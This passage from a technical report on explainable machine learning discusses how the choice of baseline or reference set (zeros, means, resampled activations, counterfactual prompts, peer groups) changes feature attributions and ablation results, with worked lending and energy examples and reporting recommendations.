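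*Back to the Baseline*, posted in December 2025, found the same dependence when the most relevant pixels were removed first, using more than 15 attribution methods, 11 ways of replacing the pixels and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper shows that the dependence arises even for a linear model. The best possible ranking depends on each feature's coefficient times its value if the test sets features to zero, but only on the coefficients if it adds random noise.

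The reverse test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most relevant pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80 percent of the score came from images unlike those the network was trained on, so the test mostly measured how the network extrapolates.

The two studies disagree about the symmetric relevance gain. With ten replacements and 12 attribution methods, *Back to the Baseline* found that rankings by this measure still changed with the replacement. It attributes the earlier, more favourable result to a lack of replacements that remove much information. This can't be the whole explanation, because Blücher and colleagues included training photographs as replacements, and these made the probability fall steeply. *Back to the Baseline* did not test patches from other photographs. Its "permutation" baseline shuffles pixels within a single image,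 unlike the permutation in this report.

*Back to the Baseline* also gives a reason not to rely on realistic inpainting. Suppose a model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, a good image generator will use the rest of the picture to fill the gap with new snow, so the model's output hardly changes and the snow seems irrelevant. A patch from another photograph would usually remove the snow but leave a visible seam. Conditional replacement in tables involves the same trade-off, since a feature can get zero relevance when its value can be inferred from the others.

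### Words from other sentences

Swapping the fourth words of "The film was not good" and "I really enjoyed this book" gives "The film was this good" and "I really enjoyed not book". The first is still grammatical but now praises the film instead of criticizing it, while the second is ungrammatical. A sentiment model's output would probably change in both cases, but only the first change clearly reflects the meaning of the removed word.

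Language models add a complication because they process text as tokens, which can be fragments of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which may become the tokens "sp" and "ending". Replacing one fragment with a token from another sentence would often produce a non-word.

They describe a way to restore the alignment with a template. The analyst writes a sentence with blanks, such as

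"{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include"

and fills them with "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His". Each blank is now a slot with a fixed meaning, like a column in a table. For each one, the analyst can supply a single replacement (such as "Sarah" for "Dave"), a list of replacements, or a function that draws one at random. Drawing from common first names compares "Dave" with the names people usually have. The set of names serves as the reference set for that blank.

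Treating the city "Palm Coast" as one feature avoids replacing "Palm" alone, which could create a place such as "Seattle Coast". But replacing the city without the state can still give "Seattle, FL", and replacing the name without the pronoun can give "Sarah" followed by "His". Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun. Each group then gets a single relevance, so the analyst can't tell how much the name and the pronoun each contributed.

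In their example, the name "Dave" had a relevance of +0.47 for "golfing" and −0.45 for "cooking". These are changes in the logarithm of the probability, so +0.47 means the name made "golfing" about 1.6 times as likely. Much of this relevance may come from the contrast between men's and women's names. If the list contained only men's names, that part would disappear, whatever the model associates with men.

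Templates suit short texts whose structure the analyst controls. There is no obvious template for a newspaper article or a long conversation.

### Shuffling the values of a layer

A neural network passes lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. In a simple fully connected layer, each neuron applies the same calculation to every input, so it is natural to shuffle the values of a given neuron, such as neuron 12, across inputs.

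Captum's *LayerFeaturePermutation* records the chosen layer's activations for a batch. By default, it shuffles one neuron's values at a time across the batch, as it would a table column, and overwrites the layer's output with the shuffled values. A mask can group neurons so that the function shuffles them together.

Captum's default can bring back the alignment problem. Many image networks apply the same detector, such as one for fur, at every location in the picture. Captum treats the detector's value at each location as a separate neuron, so shuffling one value is much like shuffling a pixel. If the analyst groups the values from all locations, shuffling moves the whole map of where fur appears from one photograph to another, and the group has the same meaning in each.

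Language models compute activations for every token position, so the prompts have to line up token by token as well. Researchers often choose pairs of prompts that differ in only one place. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) instead keeps the model's response fixed and counts positions within it, because the prompts can differ in length.

### Zeros, means or another input's activation?

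Researchers who study the internals of networks call the same operation resample ablation. They replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, randomly chosen input and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. When they average the change in output over many such inputs, they are applying marginal replacement to an activation.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research based a method called causal scrubbing on this idea. A researcher first states a hypothesis about which information each component uses. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs that share that information. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

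The main alternatives are to set the activation to zero or to its mean. To see how they differ, suppose a component outputs 6 for positive film reviews and 4 for negative ones, half the reviews are positive, and the model's score is the component's output minus 5. The score for a positive review is then 1.

| Replacement | New activation | New score | Relevance of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
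| Zero | 0 | −5 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Any other review | 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 | 1 on average |
| Another positive review | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| A negative review | 4 | −1 | 2 |

Zero gives by far the largest relevance, but most of it has nothing to do with this review. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Here the mean is 5 and the deviation is 1, so five sixths of the relevance comes from the mean, which is the same for every review. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. It still uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

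The mean can be as unrealistic here as in a yes/no column, since this component never outputs its mean value, 5. Resampling uses only values the component produces, but they may conflict with the network's other activations.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared random noise with real replacement text as ways to alter a prompt in activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on the altered prompt and restores one component's activation from the run on the original. If the original prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the altered one is "The Colosseum is in", a component matters if restoring its activation brings back the answer "Paris". The researcher could instead add strong random noise to the model's representation of "The Eiffel Tower".

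Zhang and Nanda tested both noise and replacement with a different name on 145 pairs of factual prompts with the language model GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely visible with a different name. Across several settings, the highest value was two to five times as large with noise. In a second task, noise made one component appear to harm the model's performance, although earlier research had found that the component helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into unfamiliar states, and they recommend real replacements of the same token length. They do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and real replacements gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

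### Removing information or adding false information?

A replacement taken from a real input can also mislead a model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can worsen performance: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts information about some other input or information that conflicts with the rest of the network. In the toy example, replacing the 6 with a negative review's 4 removes the evidence that the review is positive and adds evidence that it is negative.

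To keep spoofing as low as possible, they search for the best constant a for each component:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between f(x with the component set to a) and f(x)

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss, so Li and Janson attribute any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

They measured this in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". The table also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which uses activations from the same sentence with different names.

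| Replacement | Loss with the best constant, as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Another prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this definition, spoofing accounted for more than four fifths of the loss from resampling for the median component. Resampling also appears to cause nearly twice as much loss as replacing with the mean, close to the exact factor of 2 for squared error in a linear model.

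Whether spoofing is a flaw depends on the question. The best constant more accurately measures how well a model could do without a component. But relevance against a reference input is a comparison with that input, so the calculation has to include information from the reference. In the toy example, the component's relevance of 2 against a negative review is exactly its contribution to the difference between the two scores.

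*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) later found the same effect in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by replacing the activations of selected neurons. Counterfactual replacement reduced accuracy more than zeros or means did, which the paper attributes to it actively driving the model towards a wrong answer. When the activations of neurons linked to language were replaced, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks.

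For some purposes, the replacement matters less than which components the researcher ablates together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 small for backup components, which take over when another component fails. Rankings based on ablating one component at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with means. The paper's method, which ablates components in combination, scored 0.94 to 0.97 with all four replacements.

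### The choice of prompt decides what is removed

In the toy example, the component's relevance was 0 against another positive review and 2 against a negative one. Replacing an activation with one from another prompt removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions. Changing the letter of the correct answer reveals the components that carry the letter, and changing its content reveals those that carry the answer itself.

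Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show how much this can change the result for the same components. They gave language models short lists of sentences with invented labels (for example, "foo" after praise and "bar" after complaints) and asked for the label of a new sentence. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

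The models process such lists with attention heads, components that copy information between token positions. Each position has a "key", which helps determine whether a head attends to it, and a "value", which is what the head copies. Gao and Gao replaced the keys or the values at the label positions with those from a second prompt, which had the same token as the first at every position outside the changed part. The table shows the effect on the margin for eight heads.

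| Difference in the second prompt | Effect of replacing keys | Effect of replacing values |
|---|---|---|
| The two labels trade places throughout | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence belongs to the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The change in the margin appears to come from the values when the labels are exchanged and from the keys when a sentence is changed. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have missed half of the mechanism. As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin then hardly changed, whichever activations they took from the second prompt.

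They also report a mistake in their own test of whether 79 heads were enough for the task. They kept those heads and replaced the activations of the others with activations from the next prompt in the file. For some of the data, this next prompt contained the same sentences in the same order with a different pair of invented labels, so the replacements still held useful information about which sentences belonged together. With these replacements, the 79 heads had a margin of +0.49, close to the full model's +0.55. With a properly matched prompt, the margin was −0.28, which means the model scored the wrong label higher. In another dataset, the next prompt had the labels exchanged, so the replacements carried the opposite rule and made the heads look worse than they were.

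Even with well-chosen prompts, two researchers could report different important components for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for the connections needed to copy a sequence of tokens. They repeated the search with common and rare tokens and found 75 sets of connections. The sets differed with the frequency of the tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the performance.

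One way to keep such comparisons fair is to fix the pairs of prompts in advance. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark assigns a fixed counterfactual input to every sample, so all entries are tested with the same replacements.

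## Which reference set should be used, and what should be reported?

No reference set suits every explanation, so the choice should start from the comparison the reader needs. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.65 and refuses applicant B, who has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and a score of 0.6. The table lists four questions about the lender's model and the reference set that fits each.

| Question | Reference set | Relevance of income, debt | What the answer does not show |
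|---|---|---|---|
| Why does B's score differ from the average? | All applicants | +0.10, +0.20 | Why B fell short of the threshold |
| Why did the lender refuse B instead of approving the loan? | Approved applicants | −0.20, −0.10 | The smallest change that would get B approved |
| What sets B apart from similar applicants? | Applicants who earn about 50 | 0, +0.12 | How much B's score depends on income |
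| Why do women score lower than men on average? | Men, with women as the explained inputs | −0.12, +0.04 | Why incomes and debts differ, or whether the gap is fair |

The first answer is correct but of little use to B, who is better than average on both features and still has no loan.

The second answer explains why B was refused, but it doesn't show B the easiest way to get approved. Income has the larger relevance because B earns 20 less than the average approved applicant. But B is only 0.05 short of the threshold and could close that gap by repaying 2.5 of debt or by earning 5 more. Repaying debt may well be easier for B. The analyst also has to define "approved" by the model's own scores. If the set instead contains people whom loan officers approved in the past, some may score below 0.65, and the comparison would no longer explain the model's decision.

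The peers for the third question earn the same as B and owe 16 on average, so only debt can explain the difference. Income gets an attribution of zero because the analyst matched on it. An analyst can also combine this criterion with the second one, as Sudjianto and Burakov did by comparing declined applicants with similar people who had narrowly passed.

The fourth question concerns two groups, so the analyst explains every woman's score against the men and averages the results. In the example, women earn 34, owe 19 and score 0.26 on average, while men earn 46, owe 21 and score 0.34. Income accounts for 0.01 × (34 − 46) = −0.12 of the gap and debt for −0.02 × (19 − 21) = +0.04, which add up to −0.08. Sex is not an input to the model, so it gets no relevance, even if women's lower incomes result from discrimination.

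With Shapley values, it doesn't matter which group serves as the reference, because explaining men against women gives the same numbers with the opposite sign. Replacing one feature at a time lacks this symmetry. In the hiring model, a man who lifts well gets a relevance of 1 for each feature when he is explained against a woman who lifts poorly. When she is explained against him, both relevances are 0, because giving her just one of his two features still leaves her rejected.

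### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly turn the contrastive reading of relevances into a procedure with three steps:

1. **Formulate.** Write the question as a contrast, which determines the reference set. The person who needs the explanation should make this choice deliberately, instead of leaving it to the software's default.
2. **Approximate.** Draw reference inputs from that set and compute the Shapley values against each one separately.
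3. **Explain.** Summarize the results, for example with a mean and a confidence interval, a few representative comparisons, or clusters of similar ones. Before relying on a mean, plot the relevances and check their variance and interquartile range.

Their Lending Club case study applies all three steps to the high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The model uses the five features that contributed most to a larger model of three-year loans. The question was why the borrower got 0.28 when others were accepted, so the reference set was accepted applications. The text describes a threshold that accepts 15 percent of applications, but the results table gives the accepted group as 20 percent.

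As described earlier, the debt-to-income ratio had no relevance against all applicants but some against accepted ones. The confidence intervals were only ±0.0004 to ±0.0007 wide, so sampling error cannot explain the change. The third step helps to explain it. Merrick and Taly sorted the comparisons with all applicants into five clusters:

| Share of applicants | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
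|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.5% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 24.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 17.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 15.4% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14.0% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower in the two clusters with the lowest average risk and in the borrower's favour in the other three, and these effects cancel in the average over all applicants. The accepted applicants have an average risk of 0.05, so few of them can resemble the high-risk clusters, and the ratio still counts against the borrower when they are the reference set. Recently opened accounts have a relevance of at least 0.08 in every cluster, which makes them the most dependable part of this explanation.

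Merrick and Taly also drew reference values uniformly from each feature's range. With these draws, address ranked first at 0.07, followed by credit score at 0.05, and recently opened accounts fell to 0.03. An analyst who skipped the first step and used uniform draws would have given this borrower a different main reason.

The procedure doesn't determine which question the analyst should ask, so a borrower, a lender and a regulator could each follow all three steps correctly and report different relevances for the same loan.

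### Choosing references for each input

Some methods select or construct references separately for every input. An early example is GANMEX, which Shih, Tien and Karnin published in 2021 for image classifiers with many classes. It can be used to explain, for example, why a classifier predicted one species of bird and not another. GANMEX uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another classifies them as real or generated. It includes the classifier under study in the training, so that the generated image belongs to the class chosen for comparison, looks realistic and stays close to the original. This image is the baseline. The comparison is specific, but it relies on a single generated image, and the relevances depend on how well the generator works.

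In their 2025 guidelines for Integrated Gradients, Morasso and colleagues recommend using the point on the decision boundary that is closest to the explained input and within the region of the data. If the baseline is far away, the line from it to the input may cross the boundary a second time and include slopes unrelated to the part of the boundary near the input.

To find points on the boundary, their algorithm starts at a real input and moves part of the way towards a randomly chosen input of the other class. It takes larger steps when the model's probability is further from 0.5. When the predicted class changes, it turns back towards an input of the first class, and it stops once the probability is 0.5 within a set precision. The result is a blend of several real inputs, which in tabular data can mean that an applicant owns 0.4 of a home, so this baseline lacks the realism of shuffled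 values.

Morasso and colleagues tested the algorithm on four synthetic datasets. On the two datasets with two features, it found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a method that computes the boundary exactly but only in two dimensions. The largest test used 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 carried information about the class. The closest baseline gave only positive relevances, whereas a random one gave both positive and negative ones. They consider having only positive relevances an advantage because it makes the meaning of the sign clear.

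However, the signs follow largely from the choice of baseline. In a linear model, the closest point on the boundary lies in the direction of the coefficients, so the relevance of feature j is

relevanceⱼ = (score − threshold) × wⱼ² / Σₖ wₖ²

For applicant B, the closest boundary point has an income of 51 and a debt of 8, and the relevances are −0.01 for income and −0.04 for debt. The formula attributes 20 percent of the gap to income and 80 percent to debt for every applicant. These relevances describe the smallest change that would bring B to the threshold, but they do not show what is unusual in B's application. They also depend on the units, because measuring debt in dollars instead of thousands changes which boundary point is closest.

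### Similar inputs in energy data

In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) use real inputs as references and select them by similarity. For each of five buildings (a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building), they trained ten types of neural network to forecast electricity use from the previous 48 hours of data. Each hour had ten features, including past consumption, the weather and the date, so each forecast used 480 numbers. They counted an hour as an anomaly if its forecast error was unusually large.

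To explain an anomaly, they ranked the training inputs by similarity to it and kept the top 100 as the reference set. The similarity measure gave more weight to features with higher importance in a random forest. For the home, the weights could not have made much difference, because the largest was 1.35 and even a completely unimportant feature would have had a weight of 1.

They compared these sets with random ones using five attribution methods: three ways to estimate SHAP values, a permutation method, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the explained input. For each building and method, they measured how much the relevances varied from one anomaly to another. The similar sets reduced this variation in all 25 combinations, by 38 percent on average. The reductions ranged from 4.2 percent (LIME in the shop) to 80.3 percent (one of the SHAP estimators in the factory), and 15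 were statistically significant.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger interpret the lower variation as greater stability, but they did not measure how much the relevances change when the reference set is redrawn. References similar to the anomaly also tend to make relevances smaller. In a linear model, references that matched every anomaly exactly would make every relevance zero, reducing the variation by 100 percent but leaving the anomalies unexplained.

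For one anomaly in the home, the model had forecast a consumption of 1.60, but the actual figure was 4.75. Dates and times, such as the month, were the most relevant features when the references were random, but past consumption and the weather came first when the references were similar. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger describe the date features as less relevant noise that their method filters out. But if the similar inputs come from the same time of year, the month must get a relevance near zero even if the model relies on it heavily. There is also no independent evidence that the weather caused this anomaly, so the example shows that similar references change the comparison but does not establish that the comparison is better.

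Each anomaly also has its own reference set. If temperature has a relevance of 0.3 for one anomaly and 0.1 for another, the difference may come from the anomalies or from their reference sets of 100 inputs each.

### Narrow sets, old sets and convenient sets

A narrow reference set contains fewer inputs, but its estimates are not always less precise. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants whose incomes have a standard deviation of 20, including 40 close peers of B whose incomes have a standard deviation of 5. The standard error for B's income is 0.2/√1,000 = 0.006 with all applicants and 0.05/√40 = 0.008 with the peers, so the peers' lower spread almost makes up for their smaller number.

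Narrowing the reference set usually shrinks the relevance more than the standard error. If the peers earn 48 on average, B's income has a relevance of 0.02, and the standard error is 40 percent of that. Against all applicants, the relevance is 0.10 and the standard error is only 6 percent of it. A narrow set therefore works best when the analyst expects a clear difference on the features that remain unmatched. It also requires a definition of similarity, and two analysts could defend different definitions.

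A reference set can also become outdated. If average income rises from 40 to 44 while the lender keeps using the old set, B still gets a relevance of +0.10 for income, although comparing B with current applicants would give +0.06. The energy study has a similar gap. For four of its buildings, the data cover 2016 and 2017, with the first 80 percent used for training and the last 10 percent for testing. The references for an anomaly in November 2017 therefore come from August 2017 or earlier. If the factory installed new machines in September, no reference input includes them.

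Updating the reference set has a drawback too, because it changes everyone's relevances even though the model and the applicants stay the same. A lender that tracks relevances from year to year needs a fixed set for that purpose and a current one for explaining new decisions. When it replaces a set, it can compute the same applicants' relevances with both the old and new sets to see how much of any change comes from the replacement.

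The third risk arises when an analyst computes relevances with several reference sets and then picks one. The analyst can present B's income as a strength by choosing zeros, as a minor factor by choosing all applicants, or as the main weakness by choosing approved applicants. Even an analyst with no bad intent may prefer the set whose result looks most sensible, and the explanation then confirms what the analyst already believed. Lee and colleagues cite *Fool SHAP* for the risk that whoever selects the reference data can distort the explanation.

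The simplest protection is to write down the question and the selection rule before computing any relevances. If the analyst later changes the rule for a good reason, such as finding duplicate records, the report can give the results under both rules.

### What to report

Readers cannot reconstruct the comparison from the relevances alone. The table lists what they need and gives an example for B, assuming standard deviations of 20 for approved applicants' incomes and 5 for their debts. The last column shows where each point appears in the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026.

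| What to state | Example for applicant B | Checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Model output explained | Loan score, before applying the threshold | 1 |
| Feature groups | Income and debt, each on its own | 2 |
| Population and selection rule | Applicants from the past six months with a score above 0.65 | 3, which covers the distribution |
| Size and number of draws | 400 applicants, drawn once at random | 3 and 7 |
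| Relevances with 95% intervals | Income −0.20 (−0.22 to −0.18), debt −0.10 (−0.11 to −0.09) | 7, "where feasible" |
| Results under a second reasonable set | Narrowly approved applicants: income −0.06, debt −0.02 | None |

The second set should suit the same question as the first. All approved applicants and narrowly approved applicants are both reasonable choices for explaining a refusal. In the example, the narrowly approved earn 56 and owe 9 on average, so the relevances are much smaller, but income is still the main reason. All applicants would be a poor choice for the second set, because that set suits a different question and would probably give different results for that reason alone.

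Sarpong and Commey's checklist is broader because it covers all local attribution methods that divide an output among features. Its fourth item matters most for a permutation baseline because it covers whether the analyst used marginal or conditional replacement. The fifth covers how the method samples sets or orders of features, and the sixth covers the axioms the method satisfies. The second includes any processing before display, such as taking absolute values or cutting off small relevances, which can hide the direction of an effect.

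The last three items concern evidence. The eighth is a check that the relevances change when the model's learned parameters or the training labels are randomized. Researchers introduced these checks because some image methods give nearly the same picture for a trained network and one with random parameters. A method that uses only changes in the model's output should usually pass. The ninth is at least one measure of accuracy, such as an ablation test, and one of stability. The tenth is a statement of known problems that may apply.

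One of the two worked examples is a credit model with 14 features and 1,000 reference inputs from the training data. Its report gives a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, the sort of warning that the tenth item calls for. But under the seventh item, it states that the computation is exact and has no sampling error. This is true for those 1,000 inputs, but if they are a sample from a larger training set, the report should still include intervals.

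Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its main omission for permutation baselines is that it has no item for a second reference set. Researchers could complete all ten items and describe their only reference set precisely, but readers still couldn't tell whether the main finding depends on that set.

They propose a procedure for cases where two attribution methods disagree, and it also works for two reference sets. The analyst first confirms that both calculations explain the same output with the same features, then compares the type of replacement and the references, and finally checks the approximation error against a run with more samples. If two reference sets still give different relevances after these checks, the difference comes from the people in them. The report should then give both results with a description of each set, and not their average, because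 averaging would compare B with a mixture of two populations that is not the population of interest.
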